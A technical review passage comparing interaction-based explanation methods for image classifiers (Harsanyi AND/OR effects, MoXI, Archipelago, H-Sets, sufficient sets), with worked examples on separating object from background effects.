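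The averages here are measured relative to the fully masked score. An image with half its regions visible must keep, on average, at least half its score if p is 1, or at least 35% if p is 1.5. In three language models, p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. The newer version replaces this condition with smoothness and no longer assumes that large groups have no effect. Papers such as *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), on how fine-tuning changes language models, still use the older conditions.

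Ren and colleagues compared their bound with actual counts. For the three language models, the bound averaged between 184 and 293, while the networks had between 29 and 51 salient interactions out of 1,024 possible AND effects. Monotonicity failed for 10% to 15% of the sentences. Those sentences had more salient interactions in every model (66 instead of 30 in one), but still far fewer than the maximum.

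Images can break monotonicity too. If a network has learned to associate cows with grass, its score for a cow on a beach may fall when sand and sea are visible, so uncovering more of the photograph may lower the average. Zhang and colleagues report that both of their conditions hold for most inputs. The exceptions still matter because they may include the photographs in which the background misleads the network.

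Ren and colleagues list several kinds of function that have no short list of interactions. One is a score that depends only on whether the number of visible regions is odd or even. If the score is 1 for an odd number, −1 for an even number, and 0 when everything is hidden, a single region has an AND effect of 1, a pair −3, a group of three 7, and all ten regions −1,023. Another example is a score that rises and falls like a sine wave as regions appear. Image classifiers are unlikely to behave this way. A more realistic example is a network that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches, but a single OR effect can describe that.

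### Do the same interactions appear in other images?

Each photograph has its own list of interactions. Ren, Li and colleagues point out that the explanation is therefore not a single linear model for all images, since different images can activate different interactions. This flexibility improves the fit, but a list for one photograph may be useless for another. If the lists for similar photographs had nothing in common, it would be hard to believe that they describe something the network has learned.

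Zhang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with a ResNet-50 trained to detect eyeglasses. They chose 50 faces with glasses and marked the same nine parts on each: forehead, left eye, right eye, nose, left cheek, right cheek, mouth, chin and hair. A fixed grid would not have worked, because the same patch can cover an eye in one photograph and a cheek in another. They collected the salient interactions of every face and put the 100 most frequent in a "dictionary". On average, the dictionary contained 83.0% of a face's salient interactions. For 100 motorbikes classified by PointNet, also with nine parts, the figure was 68.7%.

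Nine parts form 511 non-empty groups, and each group can have an AND effect and an OR effect, so there are 1,022 possible effects. A random selection of 100 would cover about 10% of a face's list, compared with the actual 83.0%, so the lists have much in common.

But a random selection is an easy standard to beat. Nine parts form 9 single-part groups and 36 pairs, which makes 90 entries when each is counted as both an AND and an OR effect. A dictionary of 100 has room for all of them. If most salient interactions involve only one or two parts, the dictionary could cover most of them even if each face used different pairs. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would settle whether this explains the coverage. Zhang and colleagues also appear to have built and tested the dictionary on the same faces, which raises the coverage somewhat.

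Ren and colleagues argue that transfer follows from sparsity, because a network whose lists differed for every image would need an enormous number of interactions in total. This makes transfer plausible but does not prove it, because their conditions don't limit the total over all images. With nine parts, the total cannot exceed 1,022 even if every image has a different list.

### The tests of 2023

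The transfer test comes from an earlier and broader study, *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, in which Li and Zhang (2023) considered whether interactions might be only a mathematical transformation of the scores, with no further meaning. They reasoned that real patterns should be few, should recur in other images and other networks, and should consistently favour or oppose a class. They tested small networks on tables of data and image networks on simple yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a digit is a 3 or whether a face has glasses.

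Their threshold for a salient interaction was 5% of the largest effect in the same image, so their counts are not directly comparable with the newer ones. They found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. With the threshold raised to 10%, dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions. At 5%, the same coverage required dictionaries of 40 to 150.

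Li and Zhang trained several networks on the same task and calculated what share of one network's salient interactions was also salient in another. For two VGG-13 networks trained to recognise the digit 3, the share was 61% at the 5% threshold, and 95% when they counted only effects at least 30% as large as the largest. Randomly chosen groups usually had an overlap below 5%. So the two networks shared nearly all of their strongest effects, but many of the weaker ones depended on the training run.

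Chen and colleagues got quite different mixed lists of AND and OR effects from two fits of a single language model, so agreement between networks doesn't mean that such lists are stable.

To test consistency, Li and Zhang measured how often an interaction's effect had the more common sign across all images of a class in which the interaction was salient. The lowest possible value is 0.5, when half the effects are positive and half negative. The weighted average was usually above 0.8. An interaction salient in only one image automatically scores 1, but the weighting gives such interactions little influence.

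They also looked for conditions that would make the tests fail. In one experiment, they trained a network to identify a room from the strength of its wireless signals, and gave some of the training examples random labels. The dictionary then covered fewer of the salient interactions, and their signs became less consistent. Adding noise to the signals had the same result. In both cases the effects still added up exactly to the network's score, so checking the sum would not have revealed the changes in recurrence and consistency.

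The other failure matters more for image classifiers. Li and Zhang coloured photographed birds blue and patches of background red, then trained networks to tell the two apart. The networks reached 100% accuracy, but joint effects among several image patches were a much smaller share of the total than in networks trained on the original photographs. Colour was enough to classify each patch, so there was little need to combine patches.

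Li and Zhang present this as a case in which the network does not learn meaningful patterns. The list still worked as an explanation, since the network used a shortcut and the list was correspondingly simple. A short list is therefore not evidence that the network has good reasons for its decisions, and an additive one may even be a reason for suspicion.

### Other regions and other baselines

Published experiments have produced sparse lists with several choices of regions and baseline. These choices change the interaction effects, so a short list from only one setup might be a product of that setup. Zhang and colleagues masked blocks of features. Li and Zhang used parts marked by hand and replaced their pixels with average values for faces and birds, and with zeros for digits.

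Li and Zhang also tried superpixels, which need no manual marking. For two ResNets that detected glasses, the effects again fell quickly from the largest to the smallest. Some of the largest involved superpixels that together covered both eyes or half the face. These results support the claim that sparsity does not require carefully chosen parts, although the evidence is a curve and a few examples.

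However, the experiments with feature vectors and those with average pixels also used different networks, images and thresholds, so they do not show whether changing only the baseline would change the list of interactions for a photograph. The list could easily stay short while the interactions on it changed. This happened with the function (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), whose lists under the two baselines are both short but would lead a person to different conclusions.

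Another gap is that the newer experiments mask only some of the background. In the 2023 experiments on faces and birds, the marked parts were all on the face or the bird. Li and Zhang gradually faded the rest of the image from its baseline to its original content and averaged the effects over the stages. Their results on transfer and consistency therefore concern parts of the object. They do not establish whether an interaction between a dog and a lawn would recur as reliably, which may be harder to test because lawns have no parts that correspond from one photograph to the next.

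### Does the network itself work this way?

Even a short list that fits perfectly may not describe how the network computes its score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AND and OR interactions can be regarded as the network's "primitive inference patterns", but masked states only show the score when each region is either visible or hidden. For example, two networks could each receive a signal of 1 from a visible region and 0 from a hidden one. The first multiplies the signals from the head and body, and the second outputs the smaller one. Both give 1 when the two regions are visible and 0 otherwise, so both have the same AND effect. If each signal were 0.5, the first would give 0.25 and the second 0.5, but no masked state produces those signals.

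The objection still holds when the same interactions recur in other images. If a network gives similar scores to the masked versions of two faces, any fixed formula applied to those scores will produce similar results for both. The recurrence therefore shows that the network treats the faces alike, but not that it uses AND and OR rather than other operations.

Other descriptions can fit equally well, which is why the concession by Zhang and colleagues that AND and OR effects are only one possible representation matters. The dog photograph has an alternative list that reproduces all eight scores:

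| | Constant | H | B | G | HB | BG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND effects | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Alternative list | 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

In the alternative list, we add a single region's number if the region is visible and subtract it if hidden. We add a pair's number if both regions are visible or both are hidden, and subtract it if only one is visible. When only the body is visible, the total is 1.3 − 0.75 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.5, as it should be.

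In the list of AND effects, the body and grass together have four times the effect of the grass alone, but in the alternative list the pair has a smaller number than the grass. Neither list is wrong, because the AND effect compares states with the fully masked image, while the alternative compares them with the average over all states. A person who reads "0.8" as the amount by which the network relies on the dog and lawn together has to know which comparison was used.

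The exact AND list is unique only among AND lists, so its uniqueness cannot show that AND was the right choice. Ren and colleagues, in their paper on sparse concepts, nevertheless take this uniqueness as a guarantee of faithfulness.

The method also doesn't locate an interaction inside the network. Zhang and colleagues say that the whole network encodes the interactions, rather than particular neurons. They consider this an advantage because interactions transfer between networks while individual neurons do not. But it also means that nobody can confirm an interaction by finding the part of the network that computes it. HarsanyiNet is an exception because its units are AND effects by design.

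All the measurements of sparsity, fit and transfer described here come from Zhang's own group. Other researchers have also taken up the idea that a few interactions are enough. For example, *ProxySPEX* (2025), which presents a method for explaining language models, cites the earlier proof, but citing the proof does not independently test the idea. The group's conclusions have been more cautious than some of its titles. After reporting mostly favourable results, Li and Zhang wrote that it was still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network, and Ren and colleagues said much the same after their proof.

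## How do other methods find regions that act together?

Running the network on every masked state is practical for only about ten regions. Other researchers want to cover the whole image, which a standard vision transformer divides into 196 patches. That would mean 2¹⁹⁶ masked states, so they test only a tiny fraction of them. Their methods differ in how they choose which combinations to test and in what they report.

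### Adding one patch at a time

The photograph of the duck on the sea came from a test of MoXI (Model eXplanation by Interactions), the method of Sumiyasu and colleagues. For each number k, MoXI tries to find the k patches that together give the highest score. It builds this set greedily. It first runs the network with each patch visible alone and keeps the best one. It then tries adding each remaining patch to those already chosen, keeps the best addition, and repeats.

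The first step takes 196 runs, the next 195, and a complete ranking takes 19,306. Ranking n patches takes about n²/2 runs instead of 2ⁿ. The search usually ends much earlier because it stops once the network classifies the image correctly. Sumiyasu and colleagues report a median of six patches, or 1,161 runs. On a small transformer, the search took 0.60 seconds per image, compared with 17.9 seconds for Shapley values estimated from random samples. Grad-CAM, a common importance map based on a layer's activations and gradients, took 0.15 seconds.

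The link to interactions comes from splitting the gain from a new patch b into two parts, where S is the set already chosen:

v(S and b) − v(S) = [v(b) − v(none)] + [v(S and b) − v(S) − v(b) + v(none)]

The first bracket is the effect of b alone, which Sumiyasu and colleagues call its self-context Shapley value. The second is the self-context interaction, which is the pairwise formula with S treated as one region. Choosing the patch that raises the score most therefore takes joint effects into account, and MoXI never has to calculate an interaction. Sumiyasu and colleagues admit that the algorithm seems trivial in hindsight.

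Suppose either of two wheels gives a score of 1, both together also give 1, and a window always adds 0.4. The Shapley values are 0.5 for each wheel and 0.4 for the window, so an importance map ranks both wheels above the window, although together they score only 1. MoXI chooses a wheel and then the window, for a score of 1.4. The second wheel scores 1 alone, but its interaction of −1 with the first cancels this, so adding it would not raise the score.

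The ranking doesn't show which regions act together. The second bracket adds up the Harsanyi dividends of every group that contains b and at least one region of S. In the dog photograph, MoXI ranks the head first, then the body, then the grass. The bracket for the grass is 0.8, all of it shared with the body, but the ranking doesn't show this.

A greedy search like MoXI's can also miss a strong joint effect. If regions X and Y score 0 alone and 3 together, while region Z scores 1 alone, MoXI picks Z first. Adding X or Y to Z doesn't raise the score, so MoXI ends up with a pair that scores 1 instead of 3.

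MoXI can also work backwards from the full image, each time removing the patch whose loss lowers the score most. The interaction that matters for the first two removals, a and b, is

v(all) − v(all without a) − v(all without b) + v(all without both)

Up to a constant factor, this is the negative of the pair's OR effect. Insertion and deletion therefore respond to different relationships and can rank the same regions differently. Deletion removes the dog's body first because that lowers the score from 3.5 to 1.2, while insertion starts with the head. In photographs, insertion tends to include background patches, and deletion concentrates on the object.

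On 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, hiding 10% of the image in MoXI's order reduced accuracy to 16%. Accuracy was about 79% when the order came from Grad-CAM or from attention rollout, which builds a map from a transformer's attention weights. MoXI's order also reduced accuracy the most when Sumiyasu and colleagues covered the patches with noise or fog instead of removing them, so its advantage doesn't depend on one kind of masking. A version that ranked patches only by their individual effects did worse, which is more direct evidence that joint effects matter.

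One weakness is the stopping rule for insertion. The correct class can rank first while its probability is still very low, and the network's answer may change again if more patches appear. Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest setting a minimum probability.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, adapted the greedy search to detectors and called the result VX-CODE. The paper appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026. For each masked state, they compare the original detection with all the detector's new proposals and take the best match:

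score = largest value of (overlap of the two boxes) × (similarity of the two sets of class probabilities)

The overlap is the area the boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. A region can therefore matter by affecting the class, the position of the box, or both. In one photograph where the detector mistook a dog for a bird, VX-CODE also selected patches of sky.

VX-CODE can also add several patches per step. Adding two at a time would find X and Y in the example above, but a full search over pairs took 768 seconds per object. Yamauchi and colleagues reduced this to 96 seconds by pairing only the 30 patches that raised the score most on their own, and by stopping the search for pairs after the first 10% of patches. X and Y might not be among those 30 patches, so the faster search can still miss them.

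The benefit was small on average. For the detector DETR on the COCO dataset, the mean score as patches appeared was 0.904 with one patch per step, 0.909 with three, and 0.871 for the best earlier map. The score rose more for misclassified objects, from 0.707 to 0.738. Like the test of MoXI on the duck and other photographs, these tests measure exactly what the method maximises. VX-CODE also uses one order for insertion and another for deletion. Even so, an earlier map did better on insertion with the detector Faster R-CNN on the PASCAL VOC dataset (0.890 against 0.850).

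Yamauchi and colleagues also extend the definition of an interaction to larger groups by subtracting the effects of all smaller groups from the effect of the whole. Their definition lacks the alternating signs of the Harsanyi dividend, so it can give a nonzero interaction to regions that act independently. For example, three regions that each add 1 independently should have an interaction of 0, but the definition gives 3 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2) = −6. VX-CODE still selects sensible patches because it only maximises the score, but these interaction values do not measure joint effects.

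### Merging pairs of superpixels

*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced Archipelago, an earlier method that reports groups explicitly. It divides the image into superpixels and uses a black image as the baseline. It calculates the interaction between every pair of superpixels twice, once with all other superpixels hidden and once with all of them visible, then averages the squares of the two results. With p superpixels, this takes at most p² + p + 2 runs of the classifier, or 422 for twenty superpixels.

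Using only two contexts could miss pairs that interact only when some of the other regions are visible and the rest are masked. Tsang and colleagues assume that larger mixtures of visible and masked regions create no special effects. They tested this by adding contexts, and the ranking of the strongest pairs soon stabilised.

Archipelago then keeps the strongest pairs and merges any that share a superpixel. Each resulting group gets the score

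φ(S) = v(S) − v(none)

The Archipelago score is the total effect of a group when nothing else is visible, including the effects of its single regions. Tsang and colleagues chose this total because the interaction alone can be misread. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" overlap in meaning, so their interaction has the opposite sign to their individual effects and could be mistaken for praise. Similarly, the two wheels have a Harsanyi dividend of −1 but an Archipelago score of +1.

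The merging step loses information. In the dog photograph, the head interacts with the body, and the body with the grass. If Archipelago keeps both pairs, it merges them into one group with a score of 3.5, which shows only that the whole photograph matters. If it keeps only the stronger pair, it reports 2.5 for the head and body and 0.2 for the grass. These scores sum to 2.7, which omits the joint effect of 0.8 between the dog and the grass.

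Archipelago's scores can also hide a conflict between regions. If region C cancels the evidence in region A, Archipelago detects their interaction, merges the two regions and gives the group a score of 0, as if neither mattered.

In the main image test, Tsang and colleagues measured how well the scores agreed with human labels. They took labelled segments from COCO and checked whether segments belonging to the predicted class scored higher than the others, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the highest and lowest tenth of scores, Archipelago reached 0.919, and the best competitor, integrated gradients, reached 0.786. But this tests whether explanations look sensible, not whether they are faithful. If a network used the lawn to recognise a dog, a faithful explanation would give the lawn a high score and lose points for it.

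### Second derivatives

An alternative to masking regions is to test whether a small change in one pixel alters the effect of a small change in another. The second derivative measures this, and the Hessian matrix contains the second derivatives for all pairs of pixels. Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, adds up these derivatives along a path from the baseline to the image, much as integrated gradients does with slopes.

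Integrated Hessians fails on most image networks in their original form. These networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The resulting function is made of linear pieces, so the second derivatives that the method needs are zero almost everywhere, and Tsang and colleagues could not apply it to their image network. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth curve avoids the problem, but the explanation then describes a slightly different network. The method also requires too much computation for groups of more than two features.

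H-Sets, by Mehrotra and colleagues, uses second derivatives only to find the groups and scores them in another way. The procedure has four steps.

1. Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, divides the photograph into masks. In each mask, the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score becomes a starting point.
2. The method computes the second derivatives between this pixel and all others, after smoothing the ReLU units, and adds every pixel whose value exceeds 0.5.
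3. It repeats this from the newly added pixels until the set reaches a limit of 2,000 features for ImageNet, or 3,000 for the bird photographs of the CUB dataset.
4. It builds five such sets, scores each one and combines them into a single heatmap.

The threshold keeps only positive second derivatives, although a strongly negative one also indicates an interaction. It is also unclear how much the masks restrict the sets. Mehrotra and colleagues write that pixels merge preferentially within a mask, which would make a set containing both dog and lawn less likely. But their pseudocode uses the masks only to choose starting points.

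H-Sets scores a set of pixels by sampling random subsets of it. For each subset T, it measures the slope of the class score in the direction that changes only the pixels in T, takes the absolute value, and averages it along the path from the baseline to the image. The set's score is the sum of these averages.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe this sum as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, but it leaves out the alternating signs. In the function x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the two pixels do not interact, so their dividend is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The three subsets have slopes of 1, 1 and √2, so the H-Sets score is 3.41 if we count each subset once. H-Sets would never select this pair, because its second derivative is zero. But for pairs it does select, the score still mixes the joint effect with each pixel's separate effect. The absolute value also removes the sign, so evidence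 against a class looks the same as evidence for it.

Mehrotra and colleagues measured faithfulness with a test called ROAD. It removes the most important pixels step by step, fills the gaps with noisy values estimated from neighbouring pixels, and measures how far the output for the predicted class falls. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal importance and approaches 1 if a few have nearly all of it. The table gives averages over the four networks they tested, with ImageNet before the slash and CUB after it.

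| Method | Faithfulness (ROAD) | Sparsity (Gini) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Sets | 0.34 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.91 | 26 / 23 |
| MoXI | 0.30 / 0.58 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 16 / 16 |
| Archipelago | 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 11 / 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.60 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.36 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.60 | not reported |

H-Sets was more faithful than MoXI, Archipelago and integrated gradients on all eight combinations of network and dataset. But accounting for joint effects doesn't guarantee a more faithful map. DeepLIFT, in the last row, is an ordinary importance map that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. Mehrotra and colleagues tested it only in an appendix, where it beat H-Sets on two of the four ImageNet networks, with 0.43 against 0.34 on VGG. On the bird photographs, integrated gradients also did slightly better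 on average than MoXI.

The sparsity figures are less informative because they follow almost entirely from the size limit. Five sets of 2,000 features cover at most 10,000 of the 150,528 colour values in a standard 224 by 224 photograph. If those 10,000 values had equal scores and the rest scored zero, the Gini index would be 1 − 10,000/150,528 = 0.93. The same calculation gives 0.99, 0.90 and 0.83 for limits of 250, 3,000 and 5,000 features, where Mehrotra and colleagues measured 0.99, 0.90 and 0.85.

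Other variations suggest that the starting points matter more than the threshold for an interaction. On ImageNet, random starting points lowered faithfulness on all four networks, for example from 0.26 to 0.17 on ResNet. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 made almost no difference on the one ImageNet network tested. Since the starting points come from integrated gradients, which produces an ordinary importance map, some of H-Sets' success may be due to that map. Mehrotra and colleagues do not report the test that would settle this, which is to grow sets of the same size around the same pixels without using second derivatives.

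The H-Sets paper also tests whether the segmentation hides shortcuts that make no visual sense. In DecoyMNIST, each handwritten digit comes with a small patch that reveals the class, and a network can learn to use the patch instead of the digit. H-Sets highlighted the patch, so the masks did not force the explanation onto the digit. For this test, the paper shows example images but gives no success rate or comparison with other methods. The test also provides little evidence about interactions, because an ordinary heatmap could also find one small patch.

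### Several sufficient sets

The methods so far each explain a decision in only one way. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) show a photograph of a goldfinch that the network classifies correctly and confidently from any one of three different parts. They call a set of patches a minimal sufficient explanation if it keeps at least 90% of the network's original confidence and no smaller set within it does so.

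They divided each photograph into 49 patches and used a beam search, which develops several candidate sets at once. The largest version starts with the 15 patches that an ordinary importance map ranks highest. It tries adding each of 15 highly ranked patches to each candidate, runs the network on the results and keeps the 15 best sets. It repeats these steps until the sets reach the threshold. Because the importance map guides the search, it can miss a sufficient set in a part of the image that the map ranks low.

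VGG needed no more than 10 of the 49 patches for about 80% of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. When Shitole and colleagues took patches in Grad-CAM's order, 10 were enough for only about half of the photographs.

It is less clear how many alternatives a typical photograph has. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sets per photograph when no two sets may share a patch, and 4.51 when two sets may share one. But they also report that 79% of photographs had exactly one set when no overlap was allowed, which doesn't fit with the average or with their statement that two was the most common number. Even if the 79% figure is right, 18% of photographs had two or more separate sets, so alternatives are not rare.

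A sufficient set resembles an AND because all its patches have to be visible, and a choice between sets resembles an OR. Shitole and colleagues describe the network's decision as a "disjunction of conjunctions", such as "(eye and beak) or (wing and tail)". In the example of the two interchangeable wheels, each wheel is a sufficient set of one region, and the choice between them is a single OR effect.

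For larger sets, the match with the logical model is looser. Suppose the score is 1 whenever the eye and beak are both visible or the wing and tail are both visible, and 0 otherwise. The Harsanyi dividends are then 1 for each pair and −1 for the set of all four. A list of sufficient sets can describe this score without a negative effect, but it can't represent a region that lowers the score.

Sufficiency also doesn't show that regions interact. With a threshold of 70% instead of 90%, the head and body are the only minimal sufficient set in the dog photograph, since together they score 2.5 out of 3.5. The additive classifier with the same importance map has the same minimal sufficient set, so a person given only the sufficient sets could not distinguish the two classifiers.

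Shitole and colleagues therefore arrange the sets in a structured attention graph. Each sufficient set is at the top of a branch, and the sets below it each have one patch fewer, with the network's confidence shown next to them. This restores some of the missing information, because a person can see how much the confidence drops when each patch is removed. They found that the graphs helped people predict the network's answers on partly covered images. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2024) have since worked on finding several explanations for one image.

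### What a person can conclude from each output

The dog photograph makes the outputs easier to compare. The table leaves out H-Sets, which needs the individual pixels.

| Method | Output | Result for the dog photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Logical model with AND effects | A signed effect for each group | Head and body 1.0, body and grass 0.8, plus three single effects |
| MoXI, insertion | Patches in order | Head, body, grass |
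| Archipelago, both pairs kept | A signed score for each merged group | Head, body and grass 3.5 |
| Sufficient sets at 90% | Alternative sets of regions | Head, body and grass |

Only the logical model shows that the network uses the lawn mainly together with the dog's body. MoXI instead finds the few patches that are enough for the network to recognise the dog. That can reveal that the network benefits from the background, but not which part of the dog the background acts with. Sufficient sets are the most useful output for someone who wants to know what happens if part of the image is covered, because they show whether the network has another way to reach the same answer.

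Displaying a result as a heatmap often discards more information than the method itself does. MoXI colours each patch by how early it was chosen, which shows the order but not how much each patch added. H-Sets starts with five separate sets and then adds them into one map. If the dog's body and the lawn are both bright in that map, a reader can't tell whether they belong to the same set. Showing the five sets separately would solve this without more computation.

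## How do interactions separate the object from the background?

The list for the dog photograph has effects for parts of the dog, an effect for the grass, and one effect that needs both. An experimenter sorts such a list for a real photograph with an object mask, which has a 1 for every pixel on the object and a 0 for every other pixel. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) defines the foreground as the image's pixels multiplied by the mask, and the background as the pixels multiplied by one minus the mask.

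Each region then counts as object or background. An interaction is object-only if all its regions are object regions, background-only if they are all background regions, and mixed if it includes both. The totals for the dog photograph are as follows.

| Type | Effects | Total | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-only | Head 1.0, body 0.5, head and body 1.0 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Background-only | Grass 0.2 | 0.2 | 6% |
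| Mixed | Body and grass 0.8 | 0.8 | 23% |

Anyone who wants only the totals can get them from four runs of the classifier, however many regions the photograph has:

object-only = v(object) − v(none)

background-only = v − v(none)

mixed = v(all) − v(object) − v + v(none)

The last line is the pairwise formula from earlier, with the whole object and the whole background as the two regions. For the dog, it gives 3.5 − 2.5 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8.

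The full list is still useful because it shows which part of the dog the grass interacts with, and it reveals effects that cancel in the total. Suppose the effect was 0.8 for the body and the grass, and −0.8 for the head and the grass. The mixed total would be zero, and the dog and the grass would appear from the four runs to contribute independently. But uncovering the grass would raise the score by 1.0 if only the body was visible, and lower it by 0.6 if only the head was.

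The three formulas assume a list of AND effects. Adding OR effects makes the sorting less certain, because several lists can then match the same scores. The second list for the dog photograph had effects of 0.3 for the body alone, 1.0 for "body and grass" and 0.2 for "body or grass", and no effect for the grass alone. Sorting it gives 2.3 object-only, 0 background-only and 1.2 mixed, so the mixed share rises from 23% to 34% although the classifier is the same.

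The total of the mixed AND effects minus the total of the mixed OR effects is the same for every list that matches the scores exactly, so it is safer to report than the three separate totals. The four-run formula gives this difference because a mixed OR effect counts once in each of v(all), v(object) and v(background), and so enters the formula with a minus sign. For the second list, the difference is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

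### Dividing the mixed effect

People often want a single figure for how much of a decision comes from the background, but we can't give one without choosing how to assign the mixed effect. If we uncover the dog first, the dog adds 2.5 and the lawn then adds 1.0. If we uncover the lawn first, it adds 0.2 and the dog then adds 3.3. The total is 3.5 in either order, and the mixed effect of 0.8 is counted towards whichever region we uncover second.

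We can't determine which account is right by doing arithmetic on the scores. Taken on its own, the 0.8 is present only when the body and the grass are both visible, so hiding either one removes all of it. Swapping the names of the two regions would leave the scores unchanged, so the scores give no reason to assign more to one region than the other. Assigning all of it to the dog because the class is "dog" would rely on knowledge about the task, and a network could have learned the combination without treating the dog as the main part.

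The Shapley value divides the 0.8 equally, so the dog gets 2.9 and the lawn 0.6. In an appendix, Li and Zhang call this a fair assignment. Fairness is a good reason to split a reward equally when players have to share it, but nobody has to share a classifier's score. The lawn's 0.6 also doesn't match any change an experimenter could observe in the dog photograph, because uncovering the lawn adds either 0.2 or 1.0.

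The split also depends on how finely the experimenter cuts up the image. Suppose the front and back halves of the dog's body are separate regions, and the 0.8 appears only when both are visible along with the lawn. The lawn, as one of three regions, then gets a third of the effect, so its total falls to 0.47. If the lawn is cut in two instead, and both pieces are necessary, they get two thirds between them and the lawn's total rises to 0.73. The sorted totals stay at 2.5, 0.2 and 0.8 in both cases, as long as no cut crosses the dog's outline.

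A range is more informative. The lawn contributes between 0.2 and 1.0, or 6% to 29% of the score. Some background experiments use one end of such a range without discussing the choice. For example, *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) defines a background's effect as the change in accuracy when the same objects appear on that background instead of plain grey. This change includes any interaction between the object and the background.

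### Hiding the background, showing it, or fading it

Many experiments list only parts of the object, because each background region added to the list doubles the number of runs. The experimenter then has to decide what to do with the background while masking those parts. The next table shows the effects of the dog's head and body when the grass is always hidden, when it is always visible, and when we average the two.

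| | Grass hidden | Grass visible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Head | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Body | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Head and body | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

With the grass hidden, the list describes a dog on a blank background. It cannot show whether the classifier uses the grass, and it leaves 1.0 of the photograph's score unexplained.

With the grass visible, uncovering the body raises the score from 0.2 to 1.5, so the body's effect is 1.3. This includes the 0.8 that is added only when the body and grass are both visible. The grass's own 0.2 is included in the constant, which is the score when all the listed regions are hidden. The total is correct, and the list matches every masked state in which the grass is visible, but it attributes all its effects to the dog. A person who saw only this column could not tell that the classifier uses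 the grass.

The difference between the first two columns recovers what each of them hides. Li and Zhang state the general rule, which they call the recursive axiom:

I(S and i) = I(S, with i always visible) − I(S, with i always hidden)

Here S is any group of regions and i is one more region. For the body and the grass, the formula gives 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. An experimenter who calculates both columns therefore also has the mixed effects, but averaging the columns discards them.

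#### Averaging over background strength

In their experiments on faces and birds, Li and Zhang used a more gradual version of the average. They divided each photograph into the parts they had marked and everything else, and blended everything else with its baseline value, the average colour at each position:

background(α) = α × original background + (1 − α) × baseline

The strength α runs from 0, where the background is fully masked, to 1, where it is unchanged. The effect of a group S is then the average over all strengths:

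I(S) = ∫₀¹ I(S, with background(α)) dα

Li and Zhang say they left the background out of the interactions to reduce computation. In the bird images, for example, they marked parts such as the head, wing, tail and belly. The nine parts they marked on faces don't include the neck or clothes, so these count as background too.

For the dog, this average equals 0.9 only if the body's effect rises in a straight line as the lawn fades in. If the network starts to recognise the lawn only at a strength of 0.8, the body's effect is 0.5 for most of the range, and the average is 0.66. If the network recognises it at a strength of 0.2, the average is 1.14. The scores of the photograph and its fully masked version do not change in either case. The averaged effects also add up to the average score of many faded photographs, not the score of the original.

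Averaging makes the result depend less on a single arbitrary background. If an effect of the bird's head remains after averaging, it is unlikely to come only from an odd reaction to a blank surround. But the average cannot show how much the network relies on the background. The body's average effect would be 0.9 both in a classifier where it always adds 0.9 and in one where it adds 0.5 without the lawn and 1.3 with it.

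On handwritten digits, the fading changes almost nothing. The background is black, and Li and Zhang also used black as the baseline for these images, so most pixels outside the marked strokes are the same at every strength of fading.

Treating the whole background as one extra region would have required fewer runs and revealed more. For a face with nine parts, this takes 1,024 runs in total, whereas averaging over background strengths takes 512 runs for each strength. It would show how each group of facial parts interacts with the background, but not which piece of the background is responsible.

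#### Leaving unselected blocks visible

In the newer experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the fifteen unselected blocks stay visible in every masked state, whether they show the object or its surroundings. Applying the recursive rule fifteen times shows what the resulting AND effects contain:

measured effect of S = Σ over all L contained in the visible blocks of I(S and L)

A set of fifteen blocks has 32,768 subsets, counting the empty one, so each measured effect is the sum of 32,768 effects on the full grid. Most of these may be close to zero, but the others still make the labels unreliable, because an effect that seems to involve only the object may depend on lawn in one of the fifteen visible blocks, as the body's effect of 1.3 does.

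The same error can occur in the other direction. If the grass were one of the ten selected regions and the dog's body were always visible, the grass would have an effect of 1.0, and sorting would label all of that effect background-only. So the mixed share can be too low even when the ten regions include both dog and grass.

Large, uniform backgrounds cause another problem because their blocks can replace one another. Suppose a lawn covers twelve blocks and any one of them is enough to produce the 0.8 with the dog's body. If the experimenter selects two of the twelve, masking both changes nothing, since ten blocks of lawn remain visible. The list then includes no effect for the lawn, although the network would score the dog lower with no lawn behind it. Hiding or fading the whole background at once would reveal this, provided the experimenter reported the effects at different strengths separately.

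Zhang and colleagues calculated scores for 13 merged regions that cover the whole grid. These scores would be enough to make a list in which no region is always visible. An object mask could then sort that list, although merged regions are more likely than single blocks to contain both object and background.

### What researchers have measured

None of these papers from Zhang's group reports how many salient interactions are object-only, background-only or mixed. The available evidence is less direct.

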